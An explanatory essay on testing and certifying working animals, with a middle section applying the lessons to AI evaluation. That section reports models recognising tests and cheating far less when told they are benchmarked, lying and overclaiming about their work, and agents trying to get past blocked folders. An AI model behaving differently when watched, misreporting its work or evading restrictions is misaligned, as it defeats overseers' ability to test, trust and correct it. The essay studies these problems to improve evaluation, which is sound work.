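Rejected dogs never go to work, so nobody finds out which of them the staff were wrong to reject. Suppose a school rejects 100 dogs, 20 of which would have made good guides. A test that correctly passed those 20 would appear to make 20 mistakes, while a test that always agreed with the staff would appear perfect. As long as researchers judge tests against the staff's decisions, they can show that a test reproduces those decisions earlier and at lower cost, but not that it improves on them.

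Harvey and colleagues suggest that training may have solved the problems of the 10 dogs that qualified despite a red flag, or that the problems may return once the dogs leave the school. They recommend following such dogs through their working lives. Bray and colleagues moved toward this by requiring a year's placement, but a guide dog works for much longer than that, and some dogs that qualify are later withdrawn because of their behavior. A study that records only whether dogs pass also cannot show whether higher scores go with better work, because it counts an excellent guide dog and a barely adequate one as equal successes.

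### Predicting aggression in shelter dogs

Predicting a dog's behavior is harder for animal shelters. The staff may know nothing about a stray's past, and they test it in a noisy place full of unfamiliar dogs, days after it lost its home. An examiner might use a fake hand to disturb the dog while it eats, or show it a doll that stands in for a child. A dog that fails may be euthanized, and depending on the shelter, it can fail for a single growl or only after several bites.

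Suppose that 10% of the dogs in a shelter are aggressive, and that a test for aggression is 80% sensitive and 80% specific. Among 1,000 dogs, it flags 80 of the 100 aggressive ones and 180 of the 900 others. Only 80 of the 260 flagged dogs (31%) are aggressive, and 20 aggressive dogs pass.

The test makes adoption safer. Of the 740 dogs that pass, 2.7% are aggressive, compared with 10% if the shelter had not tested. But if the shelter kills every dog that fails, it kills more than two harmless dogs for each aggressive one. Specificity would have to rise to 91%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the flagged dogs to be aggressive.

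The shelter could retest the 260 flagged dogs and act only against those that fail twice. If the errors on the two tests were independent, 64 aggressive dogs and 36 harmless ones would fail again, so 64% of the dogs that failed twice would be aggressive. However, 36 aggressive dogs would go to new homes, up from 20 with a single test. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because a harmless dog that growled during the first test out of fear of the shelter is likely to be afraid during the second.

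### The dispute over shelter tests

Gary Patronek, a veterinary epidemiologist, and Janis Bradley used this kind of calculation to argue that shelters should stop provoking dogs to see whether they bite. They estimated in *No better than flipping a coin* (2016) that about 16% of shelter dogs show problematic warning or biting behavior. One source was a telephone survey in which 46% of people who had given up a dog blamed a problem with the animal, and 35% of those, or about 16% of the total, blamed aggression. Three other sources gave 11% to 15%. The true figure for tested dogs may be lower, because shelters usually remove obviously dangerous dogs before the test.

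No shelter test had a well-established sensitivity or specificity, so the calculations use values from a large review of tools for predicting crime by people, plus an optimistic case that did not come from the review. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity | Flagged dogs that would show the behavior | Passed dogs that would not |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 36% (violent crime) | 22% | 96% |
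| 41% and 80% (any crime) | 28% | 88% |
| 85% and 85% (optimistic) | 52% | 97% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with a coin is misleading. Only 16% of the dogs have the behavior, so a coin that picked dogs at random would be right for only 16% of its picks. The optimistic test would be right for 52%, more than three times as many. With the values for violent crime, the test would be right for 22%, hardly better than picking at random. The argument against testing therefore depends largely on which values apply to dogs, which cannot be determined from the values for people.

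Patronek and Bradley also discuss one of the few tests with real accuracy figures. In 2007, Planta and De Meester tested 330 privately owned dogs outdoors and asked the owners about the dogs' behavior at home over at least a year. When they required more than a trace of aggression for a positive result, sensitivity was 67% and specificity 95%. If those values held in a shelter with a base rate of 16%, about 72% of flagged dogs would be truly aggressive. They probably would not hold, because many of the dogs came from behavior consultants, and a test can separate known biters from ordinary pets more easily than it can sort the doubtful cases in a shelter. Still, the result suggests that a test need not be wrong about more than half the dogs it flags.

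The case against testing is stronger for serious injuries. Patronek and Bradley estimate that in a given year about 1.3% of American dogs bite someone who then seeks medical attention. Even with their optimistic values, only about 7% of the dogs a test flagged would do so. Patronek was a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, a dog research organization, and Bradley was an employee. These ties are relevant to their choice of assumptions and to how firmly they dismiss testing, though they don't affect the calculation.

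In 2007 Christensen, Scarlett and two colleagues (a different Christensen from the horse researcher) tracked shelter dogs that had been adopted after passing a temperament test. Patronek and Bradley report that 40.9% of the dogs lunged, growled, snarled, snapped or bit within 13 months. If any of these counts as aggression, the test was right about only 59% of the dogs it passed. But Patronek and Bradley add that an earlier survey found almost the same rate of growling or snarling among ordinary dogs at veterinary clinics.

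Much of that 40.9% may be normal behavior, though, since most dogs growl at something eventually. Patronek and Bradley note that none of the follow-up studies of shelter dogs reported a bite that caused an injury. *Development and Validation of an Observational Behavior Tool (LIFE™)* gives a more favorable reading of the 2007 study, in which dogs that passed showed little aggression toward their owners and little guarding of food or possessions. Both readings can be true, because a pass may help predict one kind of aggression but be of little use in predicting others. The study could not show whether the failed dogs would have behaved worse, because the shelter had killed them all.

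Food guarding is an exception, because some shelters do rehome dogs that fail that part of the test. *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* (2018) cites earlier research in which half of the dogs that guarded food in the shelter also did so at home. In another study, adopters of 96 dogs reported that six guarded food in the first three weeks and none did after three months. Food guarders were returned to the shelter less often than other dogs. When researchers could follow the dogs that failed, many of the results turned out to be false alarms, and owners could often manage the remaining dogs by feeding them alone.

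*Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?* (Clay, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) compared an Australian shelter's 15-minute assessment with reports from 123 adopters a month later. Friendliness, fear and anxiety in the shelter predicted similar behavior at home, but aggression, food guarding and distress at being left alone did not. The study could not properly test whether the assessment predicts aggression, because the shelter did not rehome dogs it considered aggressive. Only one dog in the sample was aggressive in the test with a stranger, and only one in the test with a toddler doll. The adopters of most of the assessed dogs also did not take the survey, and those with a bad experience may have been harder to reach.

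Other results suggest that some aggression is predictable. Dog Welfare Project's *Shelter Assessments as a Window into Dogs' Home Lives* summarizes another Australian study in which the shelter assessment predicted aggression toward owners but was less reliable for aggression toward strangers and other dogs. A single pass mark for "aggression" would not show adopters this difference.

*In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters* (Paterson, Phillips and colleagues, 2020), by the same Australian researchers, concedes that the tests predict problem behavior poorly. It argues that the results are still useful when staff combine them with the previous owner's account and observations from the dog's whole stay. Staff can use the results to match a dog with a suitable home or to choose dogs for training. These uses can tolerate many errors, since a dog wrongly flagged may be given unnecessary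 training rather than euthanized.

Patronek's later position is compatible with much of this defense. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) news item *Study* (2019), a later review he led called for a moratorium on using these tests as the only basis for deciding a dog's fate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether provoking dogs adds anything to a good history and ordinary observation. Patronek and Bradley would rather watch dogs on walks and in playgroups, which is kinder and closer to home life, but nobody has shown that this predicts aggression better. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) acknowledges in its *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* that nobody yet knows whether any one source of information is more predictive than another.

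### Rideability and accidents in horses

The horse studies by Rundgren, König von Borstel and their colleagues support the more limited claim that some test reactions, such as refusing to cross a bridge, match riders' opinions of their horses. But those riders already knew their horses, so the match shows that two assessments agree, not that the test predicts later behavior. Comparing temperament scores with rideability marks from the same performance test has the same limitation.

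A riding school mainly needs to know whether a horse is likely to hurt someone. To find out, researchers would have to test horses and then record falls, kicks and bolting over months or years of riding. These studies did not do this, so they give no estimate of how much safer a horse with a good score is.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of horses are involved in a serious fall each year, and that a test flags a fifth of horses as nervous, and these are three times as likely as the rest to be involved in one. Among 1,000 horses, about nine of the 200 flagged horses would have a serious fall in a year, along with 11 of the other 800. The test would be informative, but more than half of the falls would involve horses that had passed. A researcher with 100 horses would see about two falls a year, too few to detect the difference. The study would also have to record the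 hours ridden and the skill of the riders, because schools tend to give their calmest horses to beginners, who fall off more often.

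## Cues from the handler and awareness of being tested

An animal can do well in a test by reacting to the examiner. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a German horse that drew crowds in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the people who questioned him. They made tiny involuntary movements when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them. If the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Hans's trainer did not know he was giving signals, and Pfungst found it hard to stop giving them even after he knew about them.

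A police dog is in a similar position, because it searches alongside a handler who often has a firm opinion about where the drugs are. When the dog finds a scent it knows, it gives an alert, a trained signal such as sitting, lying down or barking. In most American states an alert from a certified dog entitles police to search a car, so it matters whether the dog is responding to a scent or to the handler's suspicion.

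### Searches with nothing to find

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether a handler's belief could produce alerts. The researchers recruited 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies. According to the trade site AviationPros, 13 of the dogs searched for drugs, three for explosives and two for both. The dogs had two to seven years' experience, and the handlers had up to 18 years. The researchers used a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives (UC Davis, 2011).

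Each team searched four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time. The researchers told the handlers that any room might hold up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the location of a scent in two of the rooms. No room actually contained a target scent, so every alert was a mistake. One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had red paper, one had decoys of sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one had red paper at a decoy.

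The handlers reported 225 alerts. Only 21 of the 144 searches produced none, and eight of those were by a single team that made no mistakes. The other 17 teams completed only 13 of their 136 searches without an alert. Each room was searched 36 times. Handlers reported 32 alerts at the red paper when it stood alone and 30 when it marked a decoy of hidden sausage, but only 17 at decoys without paper, even though the paper meant something only to the handler.

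News reports often attributed the false alerts to the handlers' beliefs, which is a broader claim than the results support. The average number of alerts did not differ significantly between the four rooms. The paper placed in some of the rooms mainly affected where the alerts occurred, although clean searches were more common in the rooms without it. The handlers expected to find something in every room. Without a group of handlers who expected nothing, Lit and colleagues could not measure how many of the 225 alerts came from expectation.

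### The trainers' objections

Many trainers and handlers were furious. Lit, a former dog handler, told NPR in 2017 that the study was "a real career-ender" (*Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs*), and she could not get handlers to cooperate in further research. Mark Rispoli, legal counsel to a California association of detection dog teams, told McClatchy-Tribune News Service in 2011 that the study was "worthless" because the teams "couldn't possibly win." He argued that a properly trained dog does the searching itself, so the handler should have no influence on it. Steve Brewer, a trainer who had worked in a police canine unit, was not surprised by the findings and said that dogs do pick up on body language and the best handlers learn to control their own.

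Rispoli was wrong that nobody could win, since a team only had to report nothing and one did, but he had a point about the deception. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) compares the experiment to a case in which police have watched a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana and leave the car without it, so the handler has good reason to expect an alert. At an ordinary traffic stop the handler has only a hunch, so false alerts might be less common there than in the experiment.

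Ensminger, a lawyer, and Papet, who runs a company that works with detection dogs, also found weaknesses in the method. To keep up the deception, an experimenter had carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into every room and put them down briefly by the door. The gunpowder was in a canvas bag and weighed about 170 grams, while many trainers use ten grams or less. Some dogs may have smelled what was left in the air. The researchers could have tested this by including a room where no one had taken the bags, but apparently did not.

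Leftover odor might explain why the dogs alerted at all, but not why the alerts were concentrated at the red paper or why no dog alerted by the doors where the bags had stood. Some handlers suggested that the dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had drooled, but drool would be no more likely at the marked spots than elsewhere.

The lack of video is a more serious problem. The observers wrote down the alerts that handlers reported, and nobody could check afterward what the dogs had done. A handler who stopped and stared at the red paper may have prompted the dog to sit. Or the dog may only have paused to sniff, and the handler, expecting an alert, called one. Either way the team gave a false alarm, but a trainer would need to know which happened, because prompting calls for work on how the handler moves, while misreading calls for a stricter definition of an alert.

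### Blind and double-blind trials

The usual remedy is to keep people from knowing where the target is. In a single-blind trial, the examiner knows but the handler does not. In a double-blind trial, nobody present knows, so the examiner can't give the location away either, for example by holding their breath as the dog approaches the right suitcase.

Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a double-blind test for a police dog association in the Pacific Northwest. According to NPR, he rolls dice beforehand to decide which suitcases or cars will contain drugs, because handlers might guess any pattern he chose himself. Sometimes several searches in a row are empty. Some new teams failed such a sequence, and Helfers thinks they kept going around an empty car until they imagined an alert.

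Searches with no target, called blanks, are essential for finding this fault. If every room holds a target, a handler can keep urging the dog on until it sits somewhere, and testers never see how the team behaves when there is nothing to find. A test needs more than one blank, because a team that gives a false alert in 20% of empty rooms has an 80% chance of passing a single blank but only about an 11% chance of passing ten (0.8¹⁰).

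The people who set up the test can leave clues too. In an Oregon court case that Ensminger and Papet discuss, a defense expert suggested that a dog could pass its certification test by following the scent of whoever had hidden the drugs. The certifying association had expected this, so its staff wore gloves when hiding drugs and walked around many other parts of the test area so that a fresh human trail would not lead straight to the drugs.

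There is less evidence about how much blinding changes the results. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the others nothing about the number. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, with no significant difference between informed and uninformed handlers. But uninformed sport handlers searched the empty area for about 69 seconds longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often.

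This result does not contradict Lit and colleagues, because nobody led the handlers to expect a scent in a particular place. It was also a weak test of expectation, because many teams had missed a target in the first two rooms, so even an informed handler might have thought that one remained in the third. Of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew that the last room was empty, two still called an alert there, so dogs evidently make some mistakes without any encouragement.

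In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between single-blind and double-blind searches. Their double-blind condition was unusual because the judge still knew where the target was, but faced a wall. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cues. The experiment suggests that a careful judge can watch without helping, but it provides little evidence about a judge who is friends with the handler and wants the team to pass.

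Requirements in the United States depend on the certifying body. Many detection dog organizations recommend blanks, and some regional associations that certify police dogs test more strictly than others. A national standard, ANSI/ASB Standard 092, covers training and certifying explosives dogs, but few teams seem to use it. In *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed handlers of explosives dogs and found that 74% had a dog certified by a national agency, but only 14% had one certified to Standard 092. The survey was small (62 handlers completed it) and recruited partly through social media. Sucher and colleagues support using both single-blind and double-blind searches in training and assessment, because handlers in the field do not know where a bomb is.

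Even a good standard test may be easier than the job. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, 56 teams took the Standard 092 assessments and searched in scenarios that imitated real deployments. Teams did significantly better on the standard test than in the scenarios at one of the three sites, with no significant difference at the other two. The difference at that site would narrowly miss significance after correcting for three comparisons, so it is a reason to keep checking but doesn't prove that the standard is too lenient.

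### How an AI system can recognize a test

AI systems can respond to cues much as Hans did. If an insurance clerk asks an assistant "This claim looks fake, doesn't it?", the assistant may say yes when it would not have said yes to a neutral question. An examiner can deal with this as Helfers does, by having the questions written by someone who does not know which claims are fake. The clerk will ask leading questions at work, so the test should also include some.

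Evaluation awareness is a different problem. Hans could react to a nod without any idea that he was being tested. A language model has learned from text that includes descriptions of how people test AI, so its internal state may carry the information that it is probably being evaluated, and that information can affect what it does next. The clues are in the test material rather than in a handler's behavior. A company with an oddly generic name, or an inbox in which every email bears on the same temptation, may be enough to suggest a test. Keeping the examiner ignorant of the right answer doesn't remove these clues. Like the scent trail in Oregon, they come from the people who set up the test.

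Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning text that many models produce before they act. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

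That figure shows that the model very often raised the possibility during tests, but how well it can tell tests from real work also depends on how often it raises the possibility during real work. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, then in an even mixture of tests and real tasks it would be correct only 52% of the times it raised the possibility, hardly better than a guess. If it did so in 5% of real tasks, it would be correct 95% of the time. An examiner should worry much more about the second case, although the model would score 96% in the test in both.

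A more direct measure is to show the model pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. Guessing would be right half the time, so a model that picks correctly in 90 of 100 pairs can clearly detect some difference, though this does not prove that it looks for one without being asked.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

A model can write that it may be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise, or it can act differently without mentioning a test. To find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behavior, researchers can vary what the model knows about the test, keep the task the same, and compare what it does.

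peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
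| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. If an examiner used a test containing such a line to certify Fable 5.2, the test could greatly underestimate how often the model cheats on work without that line. The size of the gap is uncertain. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and chose the line because it was the most telling change in an earlier experiment. The 34% also comes from an artificial test, so it is not an estimate of how often the model cheats at work.

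In the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, and peralice judged that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. A buyer who looked only at the honeypots would think it was three times as honest. In some of the honeypot runs, the model's account of its work looked so honest that peralice first suspected a grading error, but the account gave different numbers from those in the model's own code. Examiners should therefore score what a system did and check its account separately.

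Awareness of being tested can also make a system do worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. An issuer who relied on these tests could refuse a certificate to a system that would have worked safely.

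The gap may have arisen because the models misjudged what the test was for. It was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that thinks a blocked folder is a test of persistence might try to get past the block when the examiner wants to see it stop. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agent it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but naming the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

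This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change its behavior, but weaker evidence that it explains the gap between behavior in tests and in real use. Telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects restrictions is close to telling it to respect them, and most agents would probably do better with that instruction in any setting.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether telling a model that it is being tested matters. They used different models, and even Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded differently to the same line. The wording may also matter, since peralice's line specified that the benchmark measured behavior, which hints at the objective. An issuer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness with a standard adjustment, such as doubling every failure rate. It would have to measure the effect for each model version, and the effect could go in either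 direction.

### Tests built from real use

Helfers lets handlers know they are being tested but hides which cars contain drugs, so they have to treat every car the same way. For AI, the equivalent is to make tests so similar to real work that the system cannot tell them apart. A system that always suspected a test would then have no basis for behaving differently in tests and at work.

One approach is to make staged tests more realistic. AISI used Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to build a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Models raised the possibility of being tested much less often in this environment than with Petri alone. This is encouraging, but the measure again depends on what the models wrote, so they may have noticed fewer clues or just mentioned them less.

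AISI also examined whether models could distinguish its staged runs from records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is a stricter check on realism because it compares the staged runs with real work. If a model picks out the staged runs because the files are too tidy or the requests too polite, the test's designers can fix those details and compare again.

Another approach is to begin with real tasks. An examiner could take last month's requests to a company's repair agent, remove the tenants' names, and give them to the system under test. These requests would have the spelling mistakes and missing details that invented ones often lack. But the system may act differently from the one that first handled a request, for example by asking the tenant a question that nobody asked at the time. The examiner then has to invent the tenant's answer, and has to invent more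 as the task goes on.

Real work also contains few of the situations that matter most for safety. If one request in 10,000 includes a hidden malicious instruction, an examiner would need about a million requests to collect 100 examples. It is more practical to plant such instructions in ordinary requests, but the AI system may then recognize the test from the planted part. Helfers's task is easier because a bag of drugs smells the same in a test car as in a smuggler's car.

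Hsu and Arnesen describe OpenAI as beginning to track the gap between staged tests and real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behavior. A certificate issuer could similarly let a system that has passed its test start work under close supervision, then compare its failure rate there with its rate in the test.

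The rarer the failures are, the longer the supervision must last. If a system broke a rule in 7% of test cases but 34% of comparable real ones, the issuer would usually notice the difference within 20 real cases, because it would see about seven failures instead of the one or two it expected. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.5%, the issuer would need around 2,000 cases to see ten failures instead of two.

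## What a working-animal certificate covers and how failures are recorded

An animal that passes a test also needs a document setting out what the pass permits. The American Working Dog Association's *Service Dog Canine Certification Program* (2022) states this unusually plainly. Its certificate, which no law requires, lasts one year, covers only the dog and handler who took the test together, and reflects only how they performed that day. The program is right to state that last limit, but a shopkeeper who sees the certificate ten months later will take it as a forecast of how the pair will perform. The certificate would be of little use to anyone if it didn't help predict that.

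### One dog and one handler

Under the International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025), a guide dog's handler decides when to cross a road, and the dog must stop or refuse to move if a vehicle is about to cross their path. A mobility instructor first assesses the dog's work, partly while blindfolded. The handler and dog then train together for at least ten days. Because a test of the dog alone would miss the handler's part, the school evaluates them both separately and as a team.

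The client's daily life determines part of the range of conditions a dog is certified for. The dog must be able to work where its client needs it, and it has to master buses or trains only if the client uses them. A dog certified with someone in a quiet village may never have shown that it can cope with a subway station.

The federation distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It recommends, but does not require, that at least one of the people certifying a team did not train it.

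Assistance Dogs International (ADI) accredits schools that train dogs for people with many kinds of disability. ADI's *2023 Compliance Guidance Notes* call for at least three tasks that help with the client's disability. Its Public Access Test checks that the dog is stable and unobtrusive in public and that the client can control it. The notes warn that this test does not replace tests of the tasks. A dog could lie quietly under a restaurant table and still fail to wake its owner when a smoke alarm sounds, so anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which kind of test the dog passed.

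A dog that is unfit to work with one handler can be fit to work with another. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) describes what Guide Dogs, the British charity, does with a dog that can no longer work with its owner. If staff think the dog could work for someone with different needs or a different home, they retrain it and match it with a new owner. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of the handler is whoever reviews its output. Replacing staff who approve every order with staff who look at a list each morning would be a material change, even if the software stayed the same.

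### Rules in different places

The table compares certificates for assistance dogs, including guide dogs.

| Scheme | Test | Who conducts it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, team from an accredited school | The school's own | The school | Until the expiry date on the school's identification card | Expiry, or the school revokes the card |
| British Columbia, other teams | 40 tasks, all of which the team must pass | Assessors chosen by a dog training company | Two years | Expiry, retirement, death, permanent disability, threatening behavior or false information |
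| Germany | Practical examination where the handler lives | An accredited examining body | Until the dog turns ten, with two possible extensions of up to a year | Expiry |
| United States, federal disability law | None | Nobody | No certificate | A business may exclude a dog that is out of control or not housebroken |
| American Working Dog Association | Pass or fail test of the team | An evaluator not routinely involved in training the dog | One year | Expiry, or a change of dog or handler |

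Certification is voluntary in British Columbia, according to the provincial government's *Guide Dog and Service Dog Certification*. It gives a dog and handler stronger rights to enter public places and rent a home. Under the province's *Guide Dog and Service Dog Act* (2015), a team can qualify with a valid card from a school accredited by Assistance Dogs International or the International Guide Dog Federation. Everyone else takes a $200 assessment of whether the handler has control and the dog is calm and safe in public, according to the government's *Guide Dog & Service Dog Certification Testing*.

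The first route requires approval of both the school and the individual team. Under Assistance Dogs International's *ADI Standards* and the International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards Overview*, schools must renew their accreditation every five years. A school whose standards slipped soon after an inspection could issue cards for several years before the next inspection.

The Government of British Columbia's *Guide Dog and Service Dog Regulation* (2015) requires self-trained teams to retake the assessment to renew their certificates, while teams from accredited schools send a photograph and a copy of their card. The registrar, the official in charge, can order any team with a provincial certificate to take a new assessment. The registrar can also cancel the certificate of a dog that threatened a person or another animal in a public place, and may skip the usual warning letter if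 the dog seems dangerous. The handler then has 30 days to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

Germany allows much longer between behavioral tests. Its regulation on assistance dogs, the *Assistenzhundeverordnung* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2022), sets a minimum age of 21 months for the examination. The examiner marks each part "good," "sufficient" or "poor," and one "poor" fails the team. Once a team passes, the handler needs only a vet's certificate of continued health for each extension. A dog could therefore still hold a valid certificate more than ten years after its only examination. Most of these rules do not apply to guide dogs that public health insurance provides.

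Before the ministry issued the regulation, *Stellungnahme Assistenzhundeverordnung* (2022), a comment from Germany's federal chamber of vets (the Bundestierärztekammer), argued that nobody should extend a certificate without testing the team again. It said that a vet cannot judge a dog's mental health from one visit, and cannot judge the team at all if a relative brings the dog in. This is a strong objection, because serious behavioral problems can appear years after a dog qualifies, as Caron-Lormier and colleagues found in British guide dogs. A health check finds arthritis and cataracts, but it may not reveal that a dog has begun to panic in traffic.

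In the German system, a handler who applies for the examination must show a training record from an approved school, and only an accredited certification body can approve schools. The last such body gave up its accreditation because it thought the regulation made worthwhile certification impossible, according to a document of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In January 2026 nobody could hold the official examinations except those for guide dogs, so people with other well-trained dogs could not get a certificate, according to *Bürokratie abbauen, Teilhabe stärken* (Feser, Springer and colleagues, 2026). This motion came from the right-wing opposition party AfD, which wanted simpler rules, but it cites the labor ministry's own website on the stoppage.

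The United States avoids that problem by requiring no certificate. As the American Working Dog Association summarizes the law, staff may ask whether a dog is a service dog required because of a disability and what it has been trained to do. They may not ask for papers or a demonstration. This spares disabled people a fee and a wait, but a restaurant only learns that a dog is badly trained when it misbehaves.

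The European standard EN 17984 covers the whole service around the dog. iTeh Standards' *Assistance dogs* lists parts on vocabulary, welfare, professional competence, training and tasks, teams, and access. The part on teams, still listed as a draft, includes matching, instruction, aftercare and retirement. The part on access gives teams responsibilities as well as rights, according to BSI's *assistance dogs accessibility and universal access*. A standard supplies only criteria, so a school or public authority still has to examine each team and take responsibility for the result.

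### Detection dogs and horses

Certificates for detection dogs tend to be narrower. The Justice Institute of British Columbia's *JPSD STP Security Dog Validation Standards* (2020) set tests for a security worker and dog together, with separate profiles for protection work and for finding narcotics or explosives. Passing one profile doesn't show that a team can do the work in the other. The institute also says that the tasks do not cover every technique or use.

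These certificates commonly last one year, though this is not a universal legal requirement. The American Working Dog Association uses a one-year term for all its disciplines. Frequent retesting is easier for detection dogs than for guide dogs, because an examiner can hide a sample in one of ten boxes and know the right answer in advance. To test how a guide dog reacts to a car pulling out of a driveway, an examiner has to stage the event safely or wait for it to happen.

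Certification of therapy animals, including horses, is more informal. Fossati (2025), in *Correlated Subjects*, writes that the field relies mostly on professional guidelines and the protocols of individual institutions, although Italy has made its national guidelines binding. Fossati argues that people often treat a vet's certificate as a one-time technical permission, and proposes certificates that expire, continuous welfare monitoring and databases shared between institutions. The paper makes a legal and ethical argument and has no data of its own, so it cannot show how much safer these measures would make the work.

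The same issue arises when a riding school or mounted police unit assesses its own horses. The staff may know a horse far better than a visiting examiner would, but a parent booking a child's first lesson has no independent assessment to rely on. The school also has a reason to keep a doubtful horse in work if it has no replacement.

### Why qualified guide dogs stop working

A certificate's accuracy can be judged only by what happens after it is issued. Caron-Lormier and colleagues studied 7,770 dogs that had qualified with the charity Guide Dogs, worked with a blind or partially sighted person, and left service between 1994 and 2013 because of old age or behavior. Of these, 6,465 (83%) reached retirement, and the charity withdrew the other 1,305 (17%) for behavior.

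| Reason for leaving | Dogs | Share of behavioral withdrawals | Median time at work | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about surroundings | 321 | 25% | 3.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Lack of willingness or confidence | 311 | 24% | 4.4 years | 6.4 years |
| Fear or aggression | 226 | 17% | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Social behavior | 144 | 11% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chasing | 128 | 10% | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
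| Inattentiveness | 76 | 6% | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Distraction | 63 | 5% | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Excitability | 36 | 3% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Retirement | 6,465 | – | 8.5 years | 10.4 years |

Half of the dogs withdrawn for fear or aggression had left within 21 months of qualifying, so a first retest after two years, as in British Columbia, would come too late for them. A retest after one year would reach more than half of these dogs while they were still working. Dogs withdrawn for lack of willingness usually left much later. Half of them had worked for at least 4.4 years, long enough to reach a second two-year renewal. An issuer that wanted to catch both problems would need an early retest and then regular ones for the rest of the dog's career. Withdrawal dates do not show whether these retests would detect the problems in time.

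The school may have been right to qualify some of the 17% of dogs that were later withdrawn. A dog that became afraid of traffic after five good years may have deserved its pass, but one that bit someone in its second month probably should not have qualified. Caron-Lormier and colleagues could not tell whether a partnership had declined gradually or ended after a single event, such as an attack by another dog. An issuer needs to know whether the initial test was bad or the dog changed, because the first problem calls for a better test and the second for an earlier retest.

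These outcomes varied considerably by breed. In the charity's data, 84% of Labradors reached retirement, compared with 70% of German Shepherds. Guide Dogs withdrew 12% of the shepherds for fear or aggression, compared with 2% of the Labradors. These figures are a good reason to visit shepherds sooner after they start work, but not to refuse them certificates, since most still had full careers.

### What the figures leave out

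The 17% includes only dogs that retired or left because of behavior. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*, a paper on the same charity's dogs, also includes those that left because of their health. About 70% of qualified dogs retire normally, 14% leave because of their health and 16% because of behavior. In total, about three dogs in ten stop work early, and this combined figure would matter most to a blind person deciding whether to apply for a dog.

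*An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* counted partnerships instead of dogs and got a much higher figure. Of its 118 pairings of a handler and a dog, 36% had ended with the dog going back to the school before retirement age. A third were still working, and some of those could yet fail. Among the 79 that had ended, 54% had ended with a return. A dog is not necessarily at fault when a partnership breaks down, and it may work well with someone else. The British figures are therefore the better guide for a certificate that covers a dog, but returns also matter for one that covers a particular pair.

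Counting behavioral withdrawals per year of work is useful because dogs work for different lengths of time. The average working lives that Caron-Lormier and colleagues report imply that the 7,770 dogs worked roughly 59,000 years in total, with about 2.2 such withdrawals per 100 years. At that rate, a school with 500 working teams would expect 11 withdrawals a year, and 25 would be a reason to look for a cause.

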